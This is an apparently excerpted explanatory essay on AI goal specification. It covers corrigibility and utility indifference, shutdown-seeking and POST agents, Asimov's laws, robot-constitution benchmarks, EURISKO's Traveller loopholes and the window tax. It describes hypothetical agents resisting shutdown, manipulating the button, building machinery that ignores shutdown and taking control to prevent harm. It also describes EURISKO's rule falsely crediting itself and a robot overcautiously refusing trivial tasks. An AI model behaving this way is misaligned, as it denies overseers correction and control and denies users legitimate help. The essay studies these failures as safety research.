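| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent behaves as intended only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as the job. Designers can't set that value in advance because they don't know how well the job will go. If luck makes the job worth 30 points, 10 points for shutting down is again too few.

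Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction that adjusts itself. If a is the agent's action before anyone decides about the button, then

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E[U_N | not pressed; a] is the normal score the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and the other term is the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The correction f(a) replaces the expected score for shutting down with the expected score for carrying on. The expected total is then E[U_N | not pressed; a] whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up any expected score to change the chance of a press. f(a) is already fixed when the agent chooses its last action, so it doesn't affect that choice, and the agent shuts down when told.

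### How indifference fails

The same cancellation makes the agent indifferent to whether shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose machinery that obeys the button gives a normal score of 10 and a shutdown score of 0. Machinery that ignores the button is slightly easier to program, so its normal score is 10.01, but its shutdown score is −1,000 because it keeps running after the agent has stopped. If the agent builds the second kind and somebody presses the button, the correction adds 1,010.01 to the shutdown score of −1,000, for a total of 10.01. Because the correction fully offsets the loss, the agent builds the machinery that ignores the button to gain an extra 0.01 points. This machinery resembles the helpers that got round the 50-kilogram limit, but the agent built it without searching for loopholes.

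The other failure arises because the formula makes the agent judge each action as if it knew that nobody would press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin landed heads, so the expected score given an unpressed button is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and they note that an agent without access to its own button might respond to bad luck by doing something destructive to make the programmers press it.

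Armstrong's original proposal had some protection against this. He recommended tying the AI's destruction to something like a quantum measurement, and his proof relied on the outcome being independent of everything that happened before. A button that people or machines can press lacks this independence, since the agent can link it to a coin flip.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempts to repair the formula. One has the agent always give the normal score a weight of 75% and the shutdown score a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button when it hits. The button then stays unpressed only in worlds where the asteroid misses. Those worlds still carry 75% of the weight, so the agent calculates that it has made the Earth much safer. Another attempt looks for an action that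 is best given the chance of a press that the action produces, but often no such action exists.

Research on the narrower problem of interruptibility went better. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong asked whether a reinforcement learning system would learn to avoid interruptions, assuming that it can't modify itself. Arbital reports that the answer depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, values each situation by the best action available from it, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what actually happened next and may come to avoid places where people tend to interrupt it, though a small change corrects this.

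### Later answers

Another approach makes the agent unsure of its goal. In the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and others, an AI tries to serve a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. It accepts being switched off because the human's decision gives it information about what they want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this works only if the AI already aims at what the human wants, which is an unsolved problem. Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection with an example close to the heroin story. An agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off by someone trying to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure about the drugs but sure of its goal.

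*Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to convert any goal into one that leads the AI to accept shutdown. It claims that the method meets most of the 2015 requirements, and it offers an extension for the one about new agents. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that a system that escapes human control would switch itself off. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, as in the bottom row of the table, though the article argues that this problem is not so serious.

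Thornley's answer is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Most models of rational choice assume that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, in which case any small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still has no preference after one is slightly improved. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. The agent prefers a full cauldron after ten minutes to an empty one after ten minutes, but has no preference between either of these and any trajectory that ends after five.

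Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the agent will be switched off after either five or ten minutes, and cutting the wire to the switch takes one minute. If it cuts the wire, it will have carried less water by the time it is switched off, whether that happens at five minutes or ten. Cutting the wire also makes it more likely to reach ten minutes, but the agent ignores that, so it leaves the wire alone. Unlike a patch, this doesn't depend on a list of forbidden ways to avoid shutdown. The agent rejects any method that leaves it with less water carried at each length, including methods the designers never thought of.

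John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. An agent with no preference between £10 and a book, even if the sum changes by a pound, might swap £10 for the book and then the book for £9, ending up a pound poorer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems showing that this need not happen. The agent can avoid the loss, for example, by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

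Thorstad's more practical objection is that POST can make agents accomplish much less. Its training methods reward agents for choosing at random among the available run lengths and for doing as well as possible within the length they choose. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it five steps and collect ten coins. An ordinary agent would press the button. The POST agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5 coins, though it has lost nothing by the measure its trainers use. Thorstad argues that the loss could be arbitrarily large, because running longer is often a good way to get more done. How much that matters depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which he thinks nobody has established.

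POST also wouldn't stop the agent from flooding the workshop, because more water gives it a better chance of success however long it expects to run. The agent wouldn't spend resources to stop the apprentice from reaching the switch, but it would have no reason to keep the water away from the switch.

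## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

A rule against harming people would seem to prevent the flooded workshop, and a rule about obeying orders would seem to protect the off switch. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, gave both rules to the robots in his stories. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read those stories as a thought experiment in engineering. He reports that Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. In outline they are:

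- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm "through inaction".
- Second Law: it must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
- Third Law: it must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the laws above.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the First Law to the story "Liar!" (1941) and the full set to "Runaround" (1942).

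### Two stories as specification failures

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, where it meets a dangerous gas. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* describes how the robot retreats to save itself, then turns back to follow the order once the threat recedes. Clarke explains that the robot has an unusually strong Third Law and has received only a weak order. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the law and the order balance.

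A simple score reproduces this behaviour. Suppose the robot loses one point for every metre between it and the selenium, and k/r points for danger at a distance of r metres. Its score is −r − k/r, highest when r = √k. If k is 100, the robot stays 10 metres away and never collects anything. In the story, the men try to drive it home by releasing more gas, but it settles on a wider circle. Raising k to 400 likewise moves the best distance to 20 metres. One of the men breaks the loop by walking into danger himself, which triggers the First Law.

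The laws as written would not produce this loop, because the Second Law outranks the Third and the robot should have walked into the gas. But Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other, and the best-scoring compromise satisfies neither. This is a specification failure but not edge instantiation, because the robot settles on an intermediate distance rather than an extreme one.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), officials patch the First Law itself. Robots keep "rescuing" people whose work involves short, fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so the officials obtain robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but doesn't require preventing harm. This stops the unwanted rescues but makes a new kind of harm possible. As Clarke describes it, such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, so the drop would not count as an injury.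 The robot could then let the weight fall, because failing to catch it would only be inaction. The clause that caused the unwanted rescues had also been preventing this plan.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov later found a fault in giving the First Law the highest priority. It requires a robot to protect a person in front of it even if doing so dooms everyone else. In a 1985 novel, one of his robots therefore formulates a Zeroth Law, which forbids harming humanity or letting it come to harm, and which overrides the First Law when the two conflict.

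The fault arises only in rare emergencies, but the new law applies to every decision. Suppose a robot believes that killing one person would lower the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by one in 100 billion. The killing would save 0.08 lives on average and end one. A robot that counted lives would refuse, but one that puts humanity strictly first would kill the person, because it ranks any reduction in the risk to humanity above any harm to an individual.

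Asimov saw some of this. A human roboticist in the novel asks whether anyone can point to humanity, or see an injury to it. The robots adopt the law anyway, because they judge themselves best able to apply it. Clarke traces the consequences in the later novels. A telepathic robot manipulates people for their own good, and may make them forget that it can read minds. Robots conclude that they must shape humanity as well as choose between humans. They take control without force, and human history becomes dull.

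Asimov needed the laws to go wrong in his stories, and he wrote that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to supply the conflicts for new plots. He also decided how his robots' brains weighed one law against another. The stories can still reveal logical gaps, because the dropped weight gets around the edited First Law whether or not anyone builds such a robot. But they aren't evidence of how often real machines would find such gaps, or whether engineers would have caught them in testing.

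### Words, risk and strict priority

Some of the laws' problems come from undefined terms. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. "Human being" is also undefined, and a designer could narrow it by skin colour or accent. The laws also depend on what each robot knows. In another story, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk as instructed, and a second serves the milk. Neither knows that it is poisoning anyone. This splits a forbidden act between two machines, much as the cauldron agent did with its helpers.

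Better definitions would help with those cases, but they wouldn't fix the problem of strict priority. Taken literally, the laws make a robot compare its options by expected harm to humans, and consider its orders only if the options tie. Suppose you ask a robot for tea. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that it scalds you when it brings the tea, and a one-in-two-million chance that you scald yourself making tea if it refuses, the robot must refuse. Exact ties almost never happen, so the Second and Third Laws would hardly ever affect what the robot does.

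You could tell the robot to ignore differences in risk below one in a million. It would then bring the tea, but small risks add up. If each errand adds a risk of 0.9 in a million, a million errands will cause about one injury. Asimov's robots rely on judgement here. In his first robot story, Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. As Clarke points out, a useful robot has to decide how much risk is tolerable. The laws contain no method for deciding this, or for weighing a likely bruise to one person against an unlikely death of another.

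### What a strong optimiser would do with "through inaction"

The First Law's duty to prevent harm has no limit of distance, time or effort. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, cite 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023, or about 7,000 an hour. If a robot in your kitchen could prevent even one more of them by leaving, it would have to leave, whatever you had asked it to do.

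A more capable machine could prevent accidents instead of rushing from one to the next. Falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning are among the leading causes of preventable death in American homes. The machine could prevent most of these deaths by keeping everyone on the ground floor of a padded building, feeding them purée and removing the baths. To do this for a whole country, it would need to control the housing, the food supply and the police. This is an example of edge instantiation, and patching the goal would probably lead the machine to a similar plan. If the designers added confinement to the definition of harm, for instance, the machine might frighten people into staying indoors.

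People could not order the robot to stop, because stopping would allow injuries that it could have prevented, and the First Law overrides such an order. Clarke notes that Asimov's robots need not obey an order to destroy themselves if obeying would harm a human. The cauldron agent resisted shutdown because doing so happened to serve its goal, whereas here the designers have written the reason to resist into the highest-ranking rule.

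### Attempts to formalise or replace the laws

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the First Law into a planning program. In their main example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They defined two kinds of constraint to prevent this. Under a "dont-disturb" constraint, any listed condition that holds at the start must still hold after every step of the plan. Under a "restore" constraint, it only has to hold again at the end, so the agent may decompress a file if it compresses it again afterwards. Dont-disturb constraints outrank the user's goal, which outranks restore constraints.

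Suppose a program must keep every item as a file or as a backup on tape. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the program checks whether it would violate this constraint. If so, the program can make a backup first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. If no safe plan exists, it should refuse the user's request.

Strict priority works here because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. A plan then either certainly breaks a constraint or certainly doesn't, so tiny probabilities never arise. But the designers still have to list the right conditions. An agent with a suitable command could free space by replacing a paper with an empty file, and this would satisfy the example constraint because an empty file is still a file.

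Weld and Etzioni left out most of the duty to prevent harm. They warned that an agent with that duty might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They also guessed that users would find such vigilance extremely annoying.

Clarke tried adding the laws that seemed implicit in Asimov's plots. One forbids a robot to help make another robot unless the new one is also subject to the laws, which would prevent it from evading them by building a helper that isn't. Others cover a robot's assigned duties and its place in a chain of command. He concluded that the extra complexity would worsen the old problems and create new ones, and that even the longer list would not always produce appropriate behaviour.

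The philosopher Susan Anderson objected to the laws on moral grounds. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", bullies order a robot to take itself apart, and the Second Law obliges it to obey. Anderson argued that a machine able to follow ethical principles might deserve moral consideration. She added that even if it didn't, people who got used to abusing something so humanlike might treat each other worse. If she is right, the laws would be an unsatisfactory machine ethics even with better definitions of harm to humans.

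In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods, who study how people work with robots, proposed replacement laws that place the main responsibility on humans. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The other two require the robot to respond to people according to their roles and allow it to protect itself only if it can still hand over control smoothly. These laws remove the unlimited duty to prevent harm, but they don't specify how engineers should write a goal that meets those standards.

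### Robot constitutions

In 2009, roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because "they are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle, since an engineer can now put English rules in the model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution and present the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built to compare constitutions.

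To make some of the test questions, the researchers had one model suggest a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph, such as adding a small child beside a robot, and another model edit the picture. They then generated instructions that would be desirable or undesirable in that scene. Other questions came from American hospital injury reports and from science fiction dilemmas. Each constitution's score is the percentage of yes-or-no judgements that match those of human raters, so guessing gets about 50%. In an adversarial version, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

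The group generated rules from the edited pictures, then used a language model to patch them automatically, before anyone ran into the problems. The model invented a case in which a rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, the First Law, applied literally, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm instead.

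| Constitution | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

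Amending the rules improved the generated ones but made Asimov's worse. Most of the gain in the top average came from the adversarial prompt. With the normal prompt, the best constitution, which was about 300,000 characters long, beat the Three Laws by only 2.6 points. The model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, whether an instruction was undesirable, so its scores are not strictly comparable.

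The rules did generalise to some extent. Sermanet and colleagues kept the test scenes separate from those used to write the rules, and rules drawn only from pictures also helped with the hospital questions. On those questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% without a constitution, 94.7% with six generated rules that nobody had amended, and 92.3% with twelve rules and ten rounds of amendment. The unamended rules therefore scored best, but the hospital set has only 163 human labels, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence.

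Fiction can also supply usable rules. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model recall decisions made by machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write rules to prevent the bad decisions. On questions from the same kind of material, these rules raised agreement with humans from 79.4% to 95.8%. Some of the rules were biased towards conflict, such as one that allowed a robot to start violence in immediate self-defence.

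In both benchmarks, a model judges actions that someone else has proposed, so neither tests what happens when an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring plan that the constitution permits. Even with the best constitution in the table, the model gave the wrong verdict on about one question in eight, and a search could concentrate on those mistakes. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Under one generated rule, the robot had to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision.

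Later work has tested narrower rules. Jindal and colleagues gave models written limits on a robot's body, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could safely handle. The models, which included GPT-5, broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although the best recognised dangers described in text more than 90% of the time. Training on examples of reasoning about such limits improved the results. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, reports that general models' safety performance fell by an average of 32% in high-risk laboratory tasks. Researchers now also measure Asimov's problem with definitions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) checks how well a robot planner complies with a single rule under different interpretations of it.

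## EURISKO and a war game whose rules were changed to stop it

Tests of robot constitutions ask a model to judge somebody else's plans, but in 1981 a program called EURISKO searched for its own plan to win a war game with a thick rulebook. Its fleet won a national tournament, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Douglas Lenat, gives the fullest account. Lenat wrote the program at Stanford University to study how a machine could discover new concepts and rules of thumb.

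The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science fiction game Traveller. Each player spends up to a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. The publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran a six-round knockout tournament over the 4 July weekend. Every design choice is a trade-off (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). Armour protects a ship but makes it less agile, and a powerful engine may need more fuel.

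A ship had about 50 such parameters with roughly ten values each, which allowed about 10⁵⁰ possible designs, far too many to try. A fleet could have up to 100 ships. Battles gave players few choices, so the fleet designs usually decided the result. The game's designers had looked for the best fleet with linear programming, the mathematics of the workshop example, and arrived at about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought something similar.

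### How the program searched

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as armour, agility and energy gun. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO made random changes to this fleet, threw out illegal designs and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser and wrote several general design rules, each of which would have predicted the winner. It checked these rules against past battles. If more than one rule held, it simulated more battles using fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. It used the remaining rules to guide the next round of changes.

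EURISKO gave each weapon a worth between 0 and 1,000, and the energy gun started at 500. Ships could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so fleets that relied on these guns kept losing, and the gun's worth fell to 100.

EURISKO never compared all the legal fleets, so its search was a much weaker form of optimisation than the argmax in the formal definition. It could also get stuck in a cycle where fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. It then kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and tried a very different fleet. Johnson reports that EURISKO simulated some 10,000 battles over several weeks, and that each battle took between two and thirty minutes.

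### The winning fleet

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one big gun. *HG Starships*, a 1995 online discussion among players including Munn and Clark, reproduces a full listing. The roles in the table are partly guesses from *Eurisko and TCS* by Pete, a player who has tried to reconstruct both tournaments.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Likely role |
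|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Unclear |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Unclear |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Surviving when nothing else does |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Unclear |

In a typical tournament battle, according to Lenat, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. That left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After the next exchange the count was 70 to 11, and after two more it was 46 to 1.

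Ship for ship, EURISKO's fleet was far weaker. In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank 15/20 = 0.75 ships, while each of EURISKO's sank 5/96, or about 0.05. Pete explains the victory with Lanchester's law, a simple model of combat in which a fleet's strength is its kill rate per ship times the square of its number of ships. This gives EURISKO a strength of 5/96 × 96² = 480 and the enemy 0.75 × 20² = 300. With only 70 ships of the same kind, EURISKO would have had a strength of about 255 and lost.

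EURISKO found its strangest ship, a tiny, unarmoured and very agile "lifeboat", by accident. In one simulation, the lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet, and the enemy failed to hit it round after round. EURISKO adopted a rule that its fleets should include such a ship, then searched for something that could destroy it. The ship it found was slow and unarmoured, and almost any normal warship would have sunk it quickly, but it carried the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous, easily aimed weapon.

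Neither ship had to fight until the final, where the opponent's fleet also had heavy armour but no very agile ships. Lenat told the opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave only its small ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle, any number of times. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

### Why it stopped short of the limit

EURISKO derived a general rule from its battles that the right choice in fleet design is almost always "nearly—but not quite—extreme". Its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. The fleet had 96 ships, though the rules allowed 100, and ships carried one small weapon of each type instead of none or many.

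This need not count against edge instantiation. The best schedule in the workshop lay exactly on the limits because every hour on chairs earned the same three points, but in the war game the first unit of something could be worth much more than the next. Most of EURISKO's ships carried a single laser, which Lenat says was useless in combat and served only to absorb damage. One of the players in Munn and colleagues explains that the defender could choose which system in a category a hit destroyed. The defender could therefore sacrifice a cheap laser to save a missile battery. Suppose each laser takes one point off a ship's score, but the first adds five points by absorbing damage and the second adds only half a point. A ship then scores 0 with no lasers, 4 with one and 3.5 with two, so the best number is right next to the minimum.

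The shared budget probably explains some of the other choices. Four more ships would have cost credits that could instead buy armour for the other 96. The fleet was still extreme compared with what the game's designers expected, and edge instantiation doesn't require every setting to be at its limit.

EURISKO's search was also biased towards extremes. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a general rule that directed the program to study cases with extreme values, and reports that the program used it heavily in fleet design. The strange fleets were therefore partly a result of Lenat's instructions, though they still had to win simulated battles to be kept.

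### The 1982 patch

The tournament directors were unhappy with the result and rewrote the rules to remove the features that had made the fleet effective. They banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. They also dealt with two other tricks that Lenat describes.

One trick involved fighters, small craft that normally need a carrier to reach the battle. EURISKO's fighters had just enough equipment to get there on their own, and they discarded it on arrival. The new rules banned this. The other trick involved fuel tenders, which the rules required each fleet to hold back from the fighting. Lenat's side used warships as tenders, so a damaged ship at the front could change places with a fresh one at the back. The rules had always allowed such swaps, but other players made them only in desperation. The directors made the swap slower.

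Johnson reports that the final rules came out only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Lenat told him this would have been too little time in the first year, but EURISKO could now reuse its general design rules. Most of its new ships were very fast and had no armour. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made these much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before, and it won again. This time the last opponent resigned because of a ship with great offensive power and almost no defence.

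Lenat writes in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". He gives no count, and his only example in that paper is a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. If a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship, for instance, and a hit reduces one ship's agility from 6 to 1, sinking that ship restores the fleet's agility to 6. The companion paper, *EURISKO*, gives the main account of the tournaments.

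### A loophole two people wide

The clearest loophole described in *EURISKO* is in the rule for crew losses. A crew hit reduces a ship's crew from n to the largest power of ten below n, so 370 people become 100 and 82 become 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, whereas a crew of 99 or 100 would have fallen to 10. A second hit would reduce the remaining crew to 10.

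If the directors had banned surplus crew, a designer could have added equipment until the ship needed exactly 101 people, so that the first hit would leave it only one short. This would be the kind of near substitute that the nearest unblocked strategy claim predicts. A better patch would make each hit remove a fixed share of the crew, because the trick depends on the sudden jump at 100.

### A new extreme or a near substitute?

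The tournament meets the three preconditions for near substitutes, since the program searched, the space of fleets was huge and the directors had never defined what they counted as a proper fleet. Even so, the main ships changed from slow and heavily armoured in the old fleet to fast and unarmoured in the 1982 fleet. A near copy of the old fleet would have kept the slow, armoured ships and replaced only what the directors had banned.

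The reason may be that the directors did more than forbid particular options. When the workshop owner limited chairs to six hours, the best schedule moved only from (8, 2) to (6, 4), because chairs still earned more than tables. If prices had changed so that chairs earned two points an hour and tables three, the best schedule would have jumped to (0, 10), with every hour spent on tables. Changing the price of large weapons and the rules for repairs also changes the value of many fleets at once, including fleets nobody meant to affect. The 1982 result is therefore better evidence for edge instantiation recurring under new rules than for the nearest unblocked strategy.

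The self-sinking ship fits that second claim better, because sinking damaged ships removed them from the front line, as swapping places had. But Lenat presents the tactic as a product of the new rules, and doesn't say that the program found it by looking for a replacement for swapping.

Another difference is that EURISKO did what its own designer hoped, since Lenat wanted to win the tournament. The goal specification that failed was the publisher's rulebook, which was supposed to produce contests between sensible fleets. One player in Munn and colleagues noticed that none of the 1981 ships could leave a battle without its external fuel tanks. This didn't matter in a single tournament battle, but otherwise an enemy could shoot the tanks off, withdraw and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of power.

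The rules for 1983 were going to ban those tanks, and Lenat wrote that he looked forward to the challenge. He later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away. The organisers might have done better to hire him to help revise the rules. A later page of *Eurisko and TCS* relays a conversation in which someone asked one of the game's insiders why nobody had consulted Lenat about which rules to change, and he answered that they hadn't thought of it.

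Lenat had to patch EURISKO too. One of the program's own rules reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and at first he couldn't see what it did. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to write because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it. He didn't have to list every way to claim false credit, but this fix was possible only because he could separate the scoring from what the program was allowed to change.

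### How good is the evidence?

The two victories were probably not luck, since an average entrant has a one in 4,096 chance of winning twelve knockout battles in a row. The program's share of the credit is harder to determine, because every morning Lenat looked through the night's results, removed rules he thought wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. He also wrote that the program had produced all the innovative designs, and that neither could have won alone.

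Another entrant came second in 1981 with a similar but less extreme fleet, so people could find this kind of design without EURISKO. That matters more for the program's reputation than for the argument about goal specifications, because Lenat and EURISKO together formed the optimiser, and both were looking for whatever won under the rules.

Most of the details, including the organisers' threat, come from Lenat himself. The 1981 fleet has better support because the game's magazine published it, though one player in Munn and colleagues notes that the magazine didn't mention a computer. The listing broadly agrees with Lenat's account, with the same total of 96 ships and the same 75 of the main type. But it has seven Wasps where he describes one small defensive ship, and the main class has a crew of 131, so the 99-and-101 trick may belong to another design. Pete couldn't find a listing of the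 1982 fleet, which is a serious gap because that fleet would show how the search responded to the patch.

For decades nobody could check the program either. *lets reimplement eurisko*, an earlier appeal to rebuild it, found almost no follow-up work beyond a disputed claim of improvements by Ken Haase. Lenat died in August 2023, and that November a programmer searched for old filenames from Lenat's thesis. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search led to Lenat's files in a Stanford archive, which had kept them behind a password during his lifetime. The files included EURISKO and material related to Traveller.

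The program now runs on modern computers, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for starting it. Neither programmer reports a new search for fleets. According to *eurisko lives*, a discussion among Traveller players, the people working on the code have promised to release the Traveller part later. Players have suggested breeding fleets with a genetic algorithm that would keep and recombine the winners of simulated battles. If that produced much the same fleet without Lenat's concepts or his morning cull, the rules were probably easy to exploit for anyone who could simulate enough battles.

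## Tax law and regulation, exploited by people and by a trained model

A tax authority faces millions of people who would like to pay less and has to keep collecting, whereas the organisers of the Traveller tournaments faced one ingenious entrant and could threaten to cancel the event. Most taxpayers search only casually for ways to pay less tax, but the wealthy can hire lawyers and bankers to search full time. Together they form an optimiser for money saved, and old tax records show how it responded when lawmakers changed the rules.

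### Houses with nine windows

In 1696 England began taxing houses by the number of their windows. Parliament wanted to tax wealth, and officials could count windows from the street as a measure of it. Adam Smith pointed out that windows were a poor measure, because a country house with a rent of £10 might have more of them than a London house with a rent of £500.

In *The Window Tax*, the economists Oates and Schwab (2015) used local tax records to study how people responded. From 1747, a household with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. A household with 10 to 14 windows owed sixpence on every window, so the tenth window cost 60 pence, or five shillings, when the average income was a little under £20 a year. The rate per window rose again at 15 and at 20 windows. The records cover 496 houses between 1747 and 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow.

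| Most windows allowed before the rate rose | Houses with one fewer | Houses with exactly that number | Houses with one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

These households went right up to the limit and stopped, as the workshop program did when its owner limited chairs to six hours.

In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, at a shilling a window. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample, and 2.9% had eight. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so part of the difference could be regional, but a regional preference for exactly seven windows seems unlikely. When Parliament extended the tax again in 1766, to houses with seven windows, the number of such houses in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds,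 according to a historian whom Oates and Schwab quote.

People also cheated by boarding up windows until the collector had gone, or by storing a few sacks of grain in a living room so that it would pass for business premises. The 1747 law set a fine of 20 shillings, at least 20 times the yearly tax on a window, for each window that someone blocked up and then reopened without telling the surveyor. Oates and Schwab think the law reduced evasion significantly, but people could still legally avoid the tax by leaving their windows bricked up.

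Oates and Schwab also simulated 1,000 households facing a similar tax. The tax led about 30% of them to cut their windows to 9 or 14, and the average fell from 16.2 to 14.1. A household that bricked up its tenth window lost the light, and the government gained nothing. No simulated household chose 10 windows, because that was never the cheapest way to get what it wanted, but 4.2% of real households had 10. Real households evidently optimised less well than the simulated ones, but their window counts still showed large spikes.

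### A tax shelter and its successors

The window tax shows people moving to the edge of a rule. A series of American leasing deals better shows what can happen after a ban, because the same industry kept redesigning the same product.

A company that owns a train can deduct the train's cost from its taxable income over several years, which is called depreciation. A city transit authority pays no income tax, so it can't use the deduction and has a reason to trade it to a company that can. The company buys the city's trains on paper, leases them straight back and claims the depreciation. The city keeps a fee and runs the trains as before.

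Most of the company's gain comes from timing, because the deductions come early and the taxable rent comes late. If a company puts off tax on $10 million of income for 15 years at a 35% tax rate, it still owes $3.5 million then, but about $1.7 million invested today at 5% interest will grow to cover it.

Congress tried to limit this trade in 1984. Under its "Pickle rule", a company that leases property to a tax-exempt body must spread the depreciation over at least 125% of the length of the lease. If it leases $100 million of equipment to a city for 20 years, it can deduct at most $4 million a year for 25 years. For a 30-year lease, the limit falls to about $2.7 million a year. So the company wants a lease that is short for tax purposes and some other arrangement that protects it after the lease ends.

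Shvedov (2004) explains the deals for Congress in *Tax Implications of SILOs, QTEs, and Other Leasing Transactions with Tax-Exempt Entities*. In its 2008 guide to settling disputes over them, *Losses Claimed and Income to be Reported From Sale In/Lease Out (SILO)*, the American tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gives the order in which the deals appeared.

| Deal | How it avoided the limit | What stopped it |
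|---|---|---|
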